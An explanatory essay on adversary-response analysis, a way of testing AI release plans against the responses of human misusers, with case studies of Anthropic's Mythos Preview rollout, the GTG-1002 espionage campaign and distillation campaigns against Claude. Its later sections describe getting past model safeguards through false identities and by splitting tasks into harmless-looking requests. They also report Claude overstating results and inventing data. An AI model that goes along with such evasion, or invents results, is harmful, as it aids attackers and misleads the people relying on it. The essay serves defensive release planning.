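# Adversary-response analysis for pre-deployment review of AI systems

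## What adversary-response analysis is and where it comes from

Adversary-response analysis is a way of testing a plan for releasing an AI system before the developer carries it out. Reviewers list who might misuse the system, work out how each of them could respond to the plan, and then work out what the developer could do about each response. "Adversary" here means a person or an organisation, such as a fraud ring, a state hacking unit or someone acting alone. Whether the AI system might itself turn against its developer is a separate subject.

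Adversary-response analysis tests the release plan, which sets out who gets the system, when, with which safeguards, and what the developer will do if misuse appears. A safeguard here is any measure that makes misuse harder, including ordinary ones like identity checks and account bans. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses "AI safeguards" more narrowly for technical measures that reduce the chance of a model helping bad actors with attacks, which fits refusal training and filters.

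An actor is a person or group who might misuse the system. Reviewers describe actors by their aims, skill, money, organisation and time, because these determine what an actor can do and how much the system would add. Uplift is the amount by which the system increases an actor's ability to cause harm. A model that explains how to do something harmful may give a beginner a lot of uplift but very little to an expert group that can already do it.

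The analysis has three steps, which military planners call action, reaction and counteraction. The action is the release plan. The reaction, or response, is whatever an actor does because of the plan. He might try harder at the same point, look for another way in, or switch to a substitute, meaning another model or method that gives him a comparable capability. His best response is whichever of these best serves his aims, given the plan. The counteraction is what the developer does in return, such as closing accounts or narrowing access.

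The third move depends on the developer still controlling the system. Users reach a hosted model through the developer's own service, so the developer can close an account or change a filter the same day. Open weights are model parameters that anyone can download, change and run, and nobody can recall them. Most counteractions are impossible after an open-weight release, so the plan has to withstand the actors' responses more or less as it was on the first day.

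"Adversary-response analysis" is a name for a group of methods. A search by topic found no AI standard with that name. Developers do similar work under other names, and the closest is threat modelling. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, describes threat modelling as a systematic process for anticipating how threat actors might use frontier AI to cause harm and for mapping the paths to that harm. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says a threat model's assumptions should cover the tools, skills and resources an attack needs, and the differing abilities of actors, from novices to advanced persistent threat groups (well-resourced teams that stay inside a target's network for a long time).

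A developer can use a map like that to decide which evaluations to run and which safeguards to build. Adversary-response analysis starts from the chosen safeguards and considers how the actors would respond. Threat modeling and adversary-response analysis overlap in practice, since the Forum also wants companies to keep updating their threat models as malicious actors change their methods. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) takes a related, mathematical approach. It models the release decision as a game between a lab and an adversary, and compares a public release with a defender-first release, in which selected defenders get access before the public does.

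A release may go through several other kinds of review. In red-teaming, testers attack or probe a system to find failures. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. In checklist review, a reviewer approves a release after confirming that each item on a fixed list of tests and safeguards is present. Such a list could come from *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in which METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve companies' policies. It identifies components such as capability thresholds (levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and need new mitigations), security for the model's weights, and protective measures at deployment. A reviewer could confirm that all of these are present without considering what an actor would do when faced with them.

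### Course-of-action analysis in military planning

The three moves come from military staffs. *Joint Planning* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2017), the keystone planning document of the US armed forces, lays out a seven-step process for getting from a mission to an order. In the third step, the staff draws up courses of action, usually two or three possible ways to accomplish the mission. In the fourth, it analyses each course of action, mainly through wargaming, in which people make decisions for both sides and then deal with the consequences. Each turn of the game consists of an action, a reaction and a counteraction.

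The simplest wargame that the Joint Chiefs describe is a detailed written narrative of the action, the probable reaction, the counteraction, the assets involved and the time used. An AI developer could adopt this version most easily, since it needs only informed people and a record of their conclusions. More elaborate games add a red cell, a team drawn mostly from the intelligence staff, which plays the enemy and tries to win.

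A military staff rarely has time to test every friendly plan against every enemy plan, so the Joint Chiefs say it should at least test each course of action still under consideration against the enemy's most likely and most dangerous courses of action. These can be quite different, and a staff that prepared for only one could lose everything to an unlikely plan or waste forces guarding against an attack that never comes.

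Another rule, important for release decisions, is that every friendly plan must face the same set of enemy plans for the comparison to be valid. If reviewers imagine a lazy fraudster when they discuss one release plan and a patient, well-funded fraudster when they discuss its rival, any difference in the results might come entirely from the difference between the fraudsters.

The technique is still in use. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), which took effect this June, includes the same cycle of action, reaction and counteraction. It also includes the same pairing of most likely and most dangerous enemy plans, as an ideal when time permits. NATO tells its planners to treat the results as data points that highlight risk and opportunity, and says that they "do not validate or invalidate" a course of action. It also notes that wargaming can require a lot of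 money, staff and time.

Developers who use the method should be just as modest about its results. A release plan that does well in the analysis has held up only against the responses the participants thought of, as they imagined them. Some of the military setting also doesn't transfer, because a military staff normally plans around one main enemy, whereas a developer faces a mix of actors with different aims.

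### Hazards and opponents who adapt

In much of ordinary risk analysis, an engineer estimates how often a valve fails or a river floods, multiplies that by the damage, and ranks the dangers. This works because the hazard doesn't change in response to the defence. Raising one stretch of a town's sea wall doesn't make the next storm shift along the coast to a lower stretch. A burglar, however, may well try the window if the front door is locked.

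A US government dispute from 2008 shows what happens when analysts apply the first kind of reasoning to the second kind of problem. In 2006, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) produced a bioterrorism risk assessment, a computer-based tool for assessing the risk of deliberate release for each of 28 biological agents. The White House wanted such assessments every two years to guide spending on biodefence. DHS built its tool around an event tree, which breaks an attack into successive steps and assigns probabilities to the possible outcomes of each. Subject-matter experts supplied the probabilities for every step, including those that were decisions by terrorists, such as which agent to use.

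The National Research Council committee that DHS had asked to review the method objected to its basic premise. The committee wrote that modelling events purely as random variables is appropriate for natural disasters, but is a fundamental problem when the events are terrorists' decisions. An intelligent opponent observes the defences and keeps adjusting his tactics to exploit any evident weakness. The probability that he picks a given course of action should therefore be "an output of analysis, not an input", derived from what he wants and can see. The committee advised DHS not to use the assessment for decisions until it had corrected this and other faults, some of them mathematical.

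It also offered replacements. The chapter *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* sets out one with three stages. The defender commits to investments too large to hide. The attacker sees them and chooses the attack that does the most expected damage. The defender then limits the damage with what those investments put in place, so a vaccine helps only if someone bought it beforehand. These stages restate action, reaction and counteraction as an optimisation problem. They also make explicit what the military version leaves implicit, that the developer of a plan has to pay for many of the counteractions before the reaction comes.

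DHS (2008) responded at length to a draft of the report, and some of its arguments are good. It said the probabilities already accounted for an intelligent opponent, because its intelligence analysts had discussed terrorists' objectives and decision processes before giving them. DHS had also polled experts in risk analysis and reported that they disagreed about whether event trees suit terrorism; some thought an analysis without event trees would have serious shortcomings. It criticized the committee's alternative for assuming that the attacker always knows which choices will do the most harm, which the US government could not always predict even after a decade of modelling. DHS argued that a realistic model would need the consequences as the terrorist perceives them, and that nobody had those data.

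*Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis* (Parnell, Smith and Moxley, 2010) repeated the committee's contrast between uncertain hazards and opponents who observe vulnerabilities and adapt. Parnell had chaired the committee, so the paper is not independent confirmation.

For someone reviewing a release plan, the DHS reply seems weakest on its first point. An expert who knows terrorists well can give a sensible probability that they will choose a particular agent, given the current defences. But if the government then stockpiles a vaccine against that agent, that probability no longer applies, and the event tree contains no rule for getting the new one. A release plan also changes the defences, so a reviewer who treats last year's pattern of misuse as fixed leaves out the response that the review is meant to examine. The complaint about all-knowing attackers is much harder to dismiss. Many people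 who misuse AI systems will not know where the weak point is, and a model in which everyone finds it at once will exaggerate the danger.

### Two release plans and a reversal

A hypothetical example with invented figures shows how much this can matter. People can misuse a developer's hosted model either by opening new accounts or by going through an approved partner, a company that has its own access to the model and passes it on to its customers. The developer has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A puts nearly all the effort into new accounts, where only 5% of misuse attempts then succeed, but 40% succeed through the partner. Plan B spreads the effort, and 20% succeed on either route.

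Suppose 90% of attempts have come through new accounts in the past, and the reviewers assume this will continue. Under Plan A, the overall success rate is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 40% = 8.5%. Under Plan B, it is 20% whatever the split, so Plan A looks more than twice as good.

Actors may respond to either plan by changing routes. Under Plan A, new accounts have become nearly useless, but 40% of attempts through the partner's access succeed, so the overall success rate is also 40% if every actor switches to that route. Under Plan B, no actor gains by switching, and the rate stays at 20%.

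| Where the attempts go | Success under Plan A | Success under Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% new accounts, 10% partner access | 8.5% | 20% |
| All on the easier route | 40% | 20% |

The ranking has reversed, although no safeguard has failed and the reviewers' measurements were all correct. The movement of misuse from a guarded route to a less guarded one is called displacement. The reviewers wrongly assumed that the 90% would stay the same. This was a load-bearing assumption, meaning one that would make the release plan fail if it were false. It was easy to miss because it entered the calculation as a statistic about the past.

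The actual outcome will probably fall between the two rows. If a share *s* of attempts goes through the partner, the success rate under Plan A is 5% + 35% × *s*, which reaches Plan B's 20% when *s* is 3/7, or about 43%. The reviewers therefore only need to judge whether more or fewer than 43% of attempts would go through the partner, and the DHS objection bears directly on that judgement. Casual misusers may never learn that the partner route is easier to exploit, but an organised group that sells access has a strong incentive to find out and tell others.

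Switching between the two routes cannot raise Plan B's 20%. But if the actors stay where they are, a developer who chose Plan B because of the second row has accepted 20% where 8.5% was available. The example also holds the number of attempts constant and leaves out substitutes, and either could matter. For instance, some actors blocked on route 1 might go to a different model and never try the partner.

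The third move is the developer's response. Suppose that under Plan A the developer monitors the partner's traffic, notices the shift, and tightens the partner's access so that the success rate there drops from 40% to 15%. Actors would still prefer the partner to new accounts, but from then on Plan A would have a lower success rate than Plan B's 20%. The result over the whole period depends on how quickly the developer acts. If all actors switch at the start, Plan A does better overall only if fewer than a fifth of all attempts arrive before the fix. This assumes that the developer takes no counteraction under Plan B.

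## Describing the release plan and the actors who may oppose it

In the two-route example, the reviewers might have caught their mistake if they had described the plan and its likely opponents more fully. More careful arithmetic would not have revealed it.

A reviewer can only work out how someone would get around a plan if the plan is specific. "We will monitor for misuse and act promptly" could mean forty analysts or one engineer who checks a dashboard once a week, and a fraud ring would behave differently in each case. The description has to cover recipients, timing and safeguards, as well as how the developer would notice misuse, how long a correction takes, and what the developer can take back. The table covers these points, with invented details, for Plan A from the example, which puts nearly all the effort into new accounts.

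| Part of the plan | Too vague to test | Specific enough to test |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients | "Trusted partners and the public" | Anyone with a payment card; one partner with 300 business customers, whom it vets itself |
| Timing | "A careful rollout" | Both routes open on the same day, with no cap on users |
| Safeguards | "Strong protections" | Identity checks and strict filters on new accounts; basic filters on the partner's traffic |
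| Detection | "Ongoing monitoring" | Automatic flags on new accounts; usage logs from the partner once a week |
| Speed of correction | "Prompt action" | One day to close an account; 30 days to change the partner's terms |
| What the developer can withdraw | "We can pause access" | Accounts and the partner's access, but not answers that users already have |

The reviewer can use the right-hand column to calculate when Plan A is better than Plan B. The partner's logs can be a week old when they arrive, and new terms take another 30 days, so the developer might not tighten the partner's access until day 37. If every actor switches to the partner at the start, Plan A is better only when fewer than a fifth of all attempts come before then. If attempts arrive at a steady rate, the release has to run for more than 5 × 37 = 185 days. Plan A is therefore better for a one-year release but worse for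 a three-month release, unless the developer gets the partner to agree in advance to faster changes.

The plan also needs at least two alternatives that differ in ways an actor would care about. Three versions of the same release with slightly different filter settings count as one plan. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies that could serve as a starting set: controlled access, a defender-first release that later becomes public, open weights with default safeguards, and open weights with almost none. *The Oracle's Gambit* includes an embargo, which keeps both attackers and defenders on the previous generation of models. Withholding belongs among the alternatives because actors respond to it too, by looking for substitutes. Plans can also differ in timing. Commey treats OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019 as the standard example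 of using timing as a policy tool.

The description should include some numerical estimates. Commey recommends estimating, for each relevant group, how long it would take to find an adequate substitute if the developer held back, and how much capability a release would add over a stated period. What counts as adequate depends on the task, since a rival model might be good enough for finding software flaws but useless for running an intrusion from start to finish. For a defender-first release, the reviewer also needs to know how quickly the chosen defenders can put protection in place and how much of the exposed software they look after. Commey would measure how much misuse the safeguards deter and, separately, how much they inconvenience legitimate users. This seems right, because a single score for "safeguard quality" would hide the trade-off between the two.

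### Claude Mythos Preview, from April to October 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced how it would release Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it judged better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The plan, described in *Project Glasswing* (2026), is a real example of controlled access for defenders. Eleven outside launch partners, among them Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, and it promised a public report on the lessons within 90 days.

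The main safeguard was limiting access to selected participants. Anthropic said it still had to develop safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to try new ones first on an upcoming Claude Opus model that posed less risk. Participants could reach Mythos Preview only through Anthropic's own service or three cloud platforms, so Anthropic could in principle cut off someone's access, but nobody could take back knowledge of flaws the model had already found.

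In the announcement, Anthropic did not explain how it would detect misuse by a partner's employee or how long it would take to suspend that partner. It may well have had procedures for both, and a reviewer inside the company could get them from colleagues. An outside reviewer would have to leave the detection and correction rows of the table empty, which is more useful than filling them with reassuring guesses.

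The plan then changed twice in six months. In June, Anthropic extended access beyond the roughly 50 existing partners to about 150 more organisations, each of which had to meet a security requirement (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 6 October, it opened an expanded Cyber Verification Program with three tiers of access. Security professionals can apply for the tier that suits their work, and those who qualify get advanced cyber capabilities with fewer blocking filters on models including Claude Mythos 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5. Existing Glasswing members move into one of the tiers.

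A review of the April plan would not cover the October one. In April, a hostile outsider had to reach the model through one of about 50 organisations. By October, he could also apply for access, so much more depended on whether Anthropic could tell a real security professional from an impostor.

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, in 2025. Commey notes that the larger model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor and that OpenAI tested the release before publication with adversarial fine-tuning, retraining the model as a hostile user might. Such tests must happen before release because the developer has almost no means of detection, correction or withdrawal for copies that people run themselves.

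### Finding the assumptions that carry the load

Once the plan is written down, the reviewer looks for the beliefs it depends on. RAND, a US research institute, developed a method for this while helping the US Army plan up to 30 years ahead. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as an assertion about the future that underlies an organisation's operations or plans. The definition deliberately leaves out whether the assertion is true, because people will defend a shaky judgement as fact. An assumption is important if its failure would force significant changes to the plan. Dewar introduced the term "load-bearing" later, in a 2002 book also titled *Assumption-Based Planning*.

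Dewar and colleagues call an assumption important only if the plan would have to change were it false. The Army expected to fight alongside allies and had spent heavily on preparing for it, but this assumption was not important by that definition, because the Army's operations would stay the same if it fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the whole concept depended on it.

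Reviewers find a plan's assumptions by looking for statements that express a choice and working out what must be true for that choice to make sense. In a military plan, "We will stress offensive operations" expresses a choice, but "We will produce the highest quality soldiers" is of little use to a reviewer, since no army sets out to produce bad ones. In a release plan, "We take security seriously" expresses no choice, but "we will admit only organisations that maintain critical software" does, and it makes sense only if those organisations can protect their access and fix what they find.

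The assumptions that planners write down may be less valuable than the ones they leave implicit. RAND's team and the developers of a draft Army concept agreed that it contained 23 assumptions, 15 explicit and eight implicit. Looking back at a sample of them, Dewar and colleagues judged that only the implicit ones were arguably important. To find implicit assumptions, a reviewer has to look for places where the plan would suffer if something went wrong and the planners have not discussed that possibility. Talking to the planners helps. Dewar also suggests showing an outsider the list and saying that these are all the load-bearing assumptions the planners could think of, which more or less invites the outsider to add an obvious one.

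Applied to the April plan for Mythos Preview, the method might produce a list like this:

- Hostile actors will not get a comparable model before the partners have fixed most of the serious flaws. Anthropic came close to stating this one, since it warned that such capabilities would spread before long.
- Partners will fix flaws about as fast as they find them. By June they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity, but that is a count of discoveries, not of repairs.
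- Nobody at the partner organisations will misuse the model or let an outsider in.
- The partners' software makes up enough of what attackers could hit.
- Safeguards that Anthropic refines on an Opus model will also work on a stronger one.

The April plan does not depend on the last belief, because the partners could use Mythos Preview whether or not it was true. A plan for wide release would depend on it heavily. Reviewers should therefore make a separate list of beliefs for each alternative.

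They also need to set a planning horizon. An assumption is vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within that period, and Dewar and colleagues point out that without a horizon, every assumption is vulnerable. The assumption that outsiders lack a comparable model could easily hold for 90 days, but it would be reckless to rely on it for five years.

Each assumption that is both load-bearing and vulnerable then gets a signpost, a shaping action and a hedging action. A signpost is an event or threshold that warns of failure. A shaping action makes failure less likely, and a hedging action prepares the organisation in case the assumption fails anyway. For the assumption that repairs keep pace with discoveries, a signpost might be an attack through a flaw that a partner had reported weeks earlier but that was still not fixed. Anthropic's $4 million in donations to open-source security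 organisations is a shaping action because it helps the maintainers who have to make the repairs. A hedging action might be an agreement with software vendors on temporary protections for any product whose repair is late.

Dewar and colleagues say that signposts must be unambiguous and must not result from deliberate deception. The second requirement matters more for a release plan than for most business plans, because an organised group that knows the developer watches for sudden jumps in a partner's traffic can avoid notice by increasing its use slowly. The reviewer should consider which actors could prevent a signpost from being triggered, and add another that those actors can't control as easily.

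The evidence that the method works is modest. Dewar concedes that the surprises it has prevented are hard to count. One of his examples is a manufacturer whose plans assumed, without saying so, that the economy would keep growing. The head of planning acknowledged this in late 2000, but the downturn came before the company had fully considered the possibility, so it was less surprised but not much better prepared. The earlier report instead judges the method by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test. But the method takes little effort to try, and the rest of the review can test the assumptions it lists.

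People are tempted to cut a long list of assumptions. Dewar and colleagues advise keeping an assumption when in doubt, and say leaders should make or approve any cuts rather than leave them to planners alone. In a release review, the people who want to launch on time should not be able to drop an assumption without others noticing.

### Describing an actor

Descriptions of actors need the same precision. The most detailed scheme for describing actors who misuse AI is in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's capstone at Tsinghua University. The scheme rates an actor on six attributes, each with four or five tiers.

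| Attribute | Tiers, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (S1–S5) | Prompts a model through existing interfaces; runs his own copy; builds tools and workflows around models; changes the weights; extends what the field thinks possible |
| Prior domain knowledge (P1–P5) | None; knows the concepts and can follow protocols; can plan an approach; carries out work and fixes problems alone; has intuitive mastery |
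| Organisational capacity (C1–C5) | One person or a tiny cluster; small group with an informal leader; group with defined roles; organisation with central command; institution that keeps its knowledge when people leave |
| Operational infrastructure (I1–I4) | Public resources; restricted or institutional access; own purpose-built facilities; large, lasting facilities |
| Financial capacity (F1–F5) | Under $1,000; up to $50,000; up to $1 million; up to $10 million; more |
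| Time horizon (T1–T5) | Under a day; up to a week; up to a month; up to six months; longer |

Financial capacity is what the actor could still buy, beyond the infrastructure he already has. Money matters partly because it buys more use of a model. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute in which larger token budgets were associated with higher success on cyber tasks (tokens are the word fragments developers use to measure usage). Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens after participants had used up their free credits. At that price, an actor in the lowest financial tier could buy less than eight million output tokens, even if he found a seller.

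Zhang fills in two profiles, which the next table summarises.

| | Radicalised graduate researcher | Small criminal group |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Ideological, pursued over months | Quick profit |
| Technical sophistication | S2 | S3 |
| Prior domain knowledge | P3, in microbiology | P2 |
| Organisational capacity | C1, alone | C2, five people |
| Operational infrastructure | I2, a shared university laboratory | I3 |
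| Financial capacity | F1 | F3 |
| Time horizon | T4 | T2 |
| Where a model would help most | Planning and logistics | Research on targets, missing knowledge |

The researcher already has most of the specialist knowledge he needs, so a filter that blocks textbook biology would barely slow him down. The criminals lack knowledge about their targets but have money and technical skill, and they want results within a week. A reviewer who described both as "moderately capable" would leave out these important differences.

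The codes don't quite match Zhang's own descriptions. He writes that the researcher has little experience of AI beyond basic consumer interfaces, which is S1, but codes him S2, the tier for people who run models themselves. This difference matters a lot for a release plan, because an S2 actor whom the developer bans can move to an open-weight model on his own hardware, whereas an S1 actor has to find another hosted service. Similarly, the criminal group rents its infrastructure but is coded as controlling its own facilities. Zhang assessed the scheme against published criteria for taxonomies but did not test whether two people would give the same actor the same codes, and these slips suggest that they might not.

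Zhang built the scheme for designing capability tests, and it leaves out some information that a review of responses needs. The codes don't record an actor's aim, although the written profiles do. Two groups with identical codes could react to a new identity check in opposite ways because one wants money and will move to an easier victim, while the other cares about a single target. The number of such actors matters too. Commey treats opportunistic attackers as a mass rather than as individuals because a broad release mainly changes how many people with few resources can act. A reviewer should also record what each actor could find out about the plan. Since Zhang covers only cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, anyone reviewing a plan for risks of fraud or harassment will have to adjust the tiers.

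### Choosing which actors to include

The six attributes allow 5 × 5 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 12,500 profiles. No review can work through that many, though Zhang lets a reviewer enter a range, such as T1–T3, when the exact tier is uncertain. The military practice of considering both the most likely and the most dangerous opponent gives a minimum of two actors. Beyond that, a reasonable rule is to add an actor only if he would respond to at least one plan under review differently from each actor already listed.

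RAND has a simpler alternative, a single ladder of attackers that Nevo and colleagues defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). As Zhang summarises it, the ladder has five tiers:

1. amateurs
2. professionals who take an opportunity when they see one
3. criminal syndicates, and insiders
4. the routine work of institutions with leading cyber abilities
5. the most important operations of the best such institutions

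The second tier includes one person proficient in information security who has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment.

RAND designed the ladder for attackers who want to steal a model's weights, and in that setting skill, money and staff probably tend to rise together. In misuse, an actor can have plenty of one and little of another. Zhang's graduate researcher has specialist knowledge and months to work but less than $1,000, so no rung fits him well. Reviewers can still use the ladder to check quickly whether a list covers the full range of actors. If every actor is on the bottom two rungs, the reviewer has left out syndicates, insiders and states. Insiders deserve particular attention in a plan like Glasswing, where the developer gives access to whole organisations.

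The actors at the two ends of the ladder test different parts of the April plan for Mythos Preview. A small group that wants money within a week would probably not get into any of the 50 organisations in that time, so its threat depends on whether it can find a substitute. A state unit with years and a large staff could target a partner's employees or systems, and its success would depend on the partner's security and how quickly Anthropic noticed. Anthropic's announcement mentioned state-sponsored attacks from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and smaller attacks on hospitals and schools. Those are sensible starting points, but a reviewer would still have to specify each attacker's aims, resources and time.

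### What developers' own policies contain

Developers' published policies are of limited help in describing these actors. Zhang reviewed the safety policies of twelve developers as they stood on 21 April 2026 and copied out every description of an actor who might misuse a model for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Four developers (Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI) described no actor in either area. Anthropic described several for weapons but none for cyberattacks, so five developers in total described no cyber actor.

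The remaining policies vary a lot in how specifically they describe an actor. Magic, a developer of coding models, was the most specific. It described a malicious actor at the level of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing power. A reviewer can use that description, though it leaves out organisation and infrastructure. Amazon and Microsoft tied some of their skill levels to education, such as an undergraduate understanding of offensive cyber operations or a PhD in a related field. In its section on weapons, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, described a person with only introductory experience of biology. For cyberattacks, it mentioned only "a determined actor" and some techniques, such as fine-tuning, that almost anyone with the skill could use.

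Zhang singles out "well-resourced", a term that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft all used, as a label that policies leave unexplained. By his figures, the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, and the sarin programme of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway in 1995, cost about $69 million. The label arguably fits both groups, although Aum Shinrikyo spent more than 70 times as much.

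The survey covers only what developers have published. A company may keep much better profiles internally, and it may have good reasons not to tell attackers whom it expects, but outsiders cannot check unpublished profiles. Zhang adds that major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek have largely not published such descriptions. These developers have the most limited counteractions, so they have the most to gain from careful profiles before release.

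### Checking the list against recorded cases

A list of actors drawn up in a meeting tends to reflect what the participants have read lately, so the reviewer should compare it with records of what people have done. Zhang used several of these records to set his tiers. In a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all cost less than about $50,000 in today's money. Among 272 US terrorism cases with usable dates, a quarter took 20 days or less to prepare and another quarter took 286 days or more. For cyber intrusions in 2025, the security company Mandiant found a median of 14 days between the break-in and its discovery, though about 12% lasted more than six months.

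These records are a reason not to list only rich and patient opponents. They are also evidence against assuming that a poor actor must be hasty, because many cheap plots may have taken months. But none of the three datasets was built to measure AI misuse, and the Mandiant figure depends on both how fast the victims noticed and how long the attackers wanted to stay. Zhang treats the time data as rough proxies and considers his top financial tier preliminary, since expensive operations are rare and hard to reconstruct.

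Reports in which AI developers describe misuse they have caught, such as the one Anthropic published in August 2025, are more directly relevant. A reviewer can note the aim, skill and organisation of each actor in these reports and check whether the list includes anyone similar. If it doesn't, the case is a good reason to add an actor.

An actor's absence from the reports is a poor reason to remove that actor from the analysis. Developers can report only the misuse they detect, mostly on services they run. Careless people are probably over-represented, and people who run open-weight models on their own machines will hardly appear. Mandiant's data on the length of intrusions has the same bias, because it excludes intrusions that nobody has discovered. A review that relied entirely on such reports would test a new safeguard mainly against people whom earlier safeguards had already caught.

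### Common errors and how to spot them

Undefined labels are the easiest error to find. Two reviewers can separately translate a phrase such as "well-resourced" into Zhang's tiers and compare their answers. If one writes F3 and the other F5, the phrase needs a number. The same exercise finds entries that describe a technique or a type of harm instead of a person, because the reviewers will have no one to assign to a tier.

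Considering only one actor is a harder mistake to spot because it can look like caution. The strongest actor is not the best test of every safeguard, but a team may pick the most capable state it can imagine and reason that a plan which stops this opponent will stop everyone. Commey assumes that sophisticated users can strip the default safeguards from open weights, while the same safeguards still deter some opportunistic users. Reviewers who consider only the state will therefore conclude that the safeguards are worthless, while reviewers who consider only casual misusers may find them excellent, so the decision could depend on which actor someone happened to choose. A reviewer can check for this by removing each actor from the list in turn and seeing whether the preferred plan changes. If one actor alone determines the result, that actor's profile deserves the most scrutiny.

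A flat profile, in which all six codes are at about the same level, usually means that someone started with a general impression of "low" or "high" and chose the codes to match. Real actors can also have flat profiles, so flatness is only a reason to check the codes again.

The most awkward error is fitting the list of actors to the safeguards. If the plan already stops every actor on the list, whoever wrote it may have included only the actors they could block. Zhang proposes a remedy borrowed from medicine and economics, where researchers register their analysis plans before they see results. Developers would write down their actor profiles before running capability tests, an outside body would check that the tests matched the profiles, and a public register would hold both, with dangerous details removed. No such body or register seems to exist yet for AI misuse. A developer can do the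 simplest part today by dating the list of actors and recording the reason for any later change.

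## Listing the responses open to each actor

Once reviewers have written down the plan and the actors, they can work out how each actor could respond to each part of the plan. They record these responses in a response matrix, which has a row for each actor and a column for each of the six parts from the earlier table: recipients, timing, safeguards, detection, speed of correction, and what the developer can withdraw.

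The next table fills in three of those columns for Plan A, with five invented actors and one response per cell.

| Actor | Recipients | Safeguards | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Casual misuser | Opens an ordinary account | Gives up after a few refusals | Ignores it |
| Criminal group that wants money within a week | Buys access from one of the partner's customers | Switches to a model with weaker filters | Finishes before the partner's weekly logs arrive |
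| Lone researcher with an ideological aim | Opens an account in his own name | Asks only for parts that look harmless | Spreads his requests over months |
| Rival developer | Buys access from resellers | Collects ordinary answers that no filter blocks | Divides the traffic among many accounts |
| State hacking unit | Poses as a business customer of the partner | Claims to be doing defensive security work | Hides among real security traffic |

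A useful entry includes the feature of the plan that prompts the response. "The criminal group buys access from a customer of the partner because new accounts need an identity check" might stop being true if the developer moved the check. "The criminal group commits fraud" is true under any plan, so it belongs in the group's profile. Some responses fit two columns. To avoid counting them twice, reviewers should enter them only under the part the developer would have to change to stop them.

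### The main kinds of response

An actor may give up. Developers hope for this, so reviewers can easily assume it without evidence. It is plausible for someone who was only curious, but much less plausible for someone who cares about a single target. An account may also go inactive because its user has moved elsewhere rather than given up.

Waiting for a wider release requires only time. The lone researcher can wait out a 90-day defender-first period, but the criminal group can't. An actor in a hurry is more likely to switch to a substitute, which could be an older method that doesn't involve AI. Reviewers should name the substitute, because "uses another model" is a real response only if another model can do the same task.

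Other actors try to gain access to the system, either under a false identity or through a partner who already has access. An actor with access can divide a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless, so a filter that checks them one at a time does not flag them.

An actor can also copy or steal the model. To copy it, he trains his own model on its answers. This technique, called distillation, needs only ordinary access, but a large amount of it. To steal the model, he has to take the weights from the developer's systems. If the weights are open, he doesn't need to steal them, and Zhang points out that the actor can then train away the model's refusals or add harmful capabilities.

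Finally, actors learn from published fixes. A software patch protects the people who install it, but it also reveals roughly where the flaw was, which helps attackers target anyone who hasn't installed it. This response matters a lot for Project Glasswing because the project's repairs are published.

### GTG-1002 and the copying of Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it describes as sponsored by the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations and that investigators confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while human operators chose the targets and approved the important steps.

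The group combined two of the responses above. Its operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. They also divided the attacks into technical tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic eventually detected the group because of its sustained activity, and banned accounts as it found them over the next ten days.

In this case, the group used the false identity to deceive the model. A reviewer who thinks of false identities only as a way past the account check would list them under recipients and miss how they weaken the safeguards. The group also used mostly standard open-source security software, so a response can be dangerous without being unusual. This account comes from Anthropic's own investigation, and Anthropic could see only what the group did with Claude. Anthropic also found that Claude often overstated its results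 and sometimes invented data, which slowed the attackers down.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with Claude in order to copy it. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily match, so a limit on each account might have caught little. The developers bought access from resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

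By September, Anthropic was accusing seven China-based developers and linking the largest campaign to Alibaba, as Internazionale reported in *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) puts that campaign at 151 million exchanges, more than nine times the February total, though this number needs some caution because ClawBeat was summarising another outlet's article. ClawBeat also mentions developers buying users' transcripts from resellers. Developers who do this don't need their own accounts, so Anthropic has no developer account to close.

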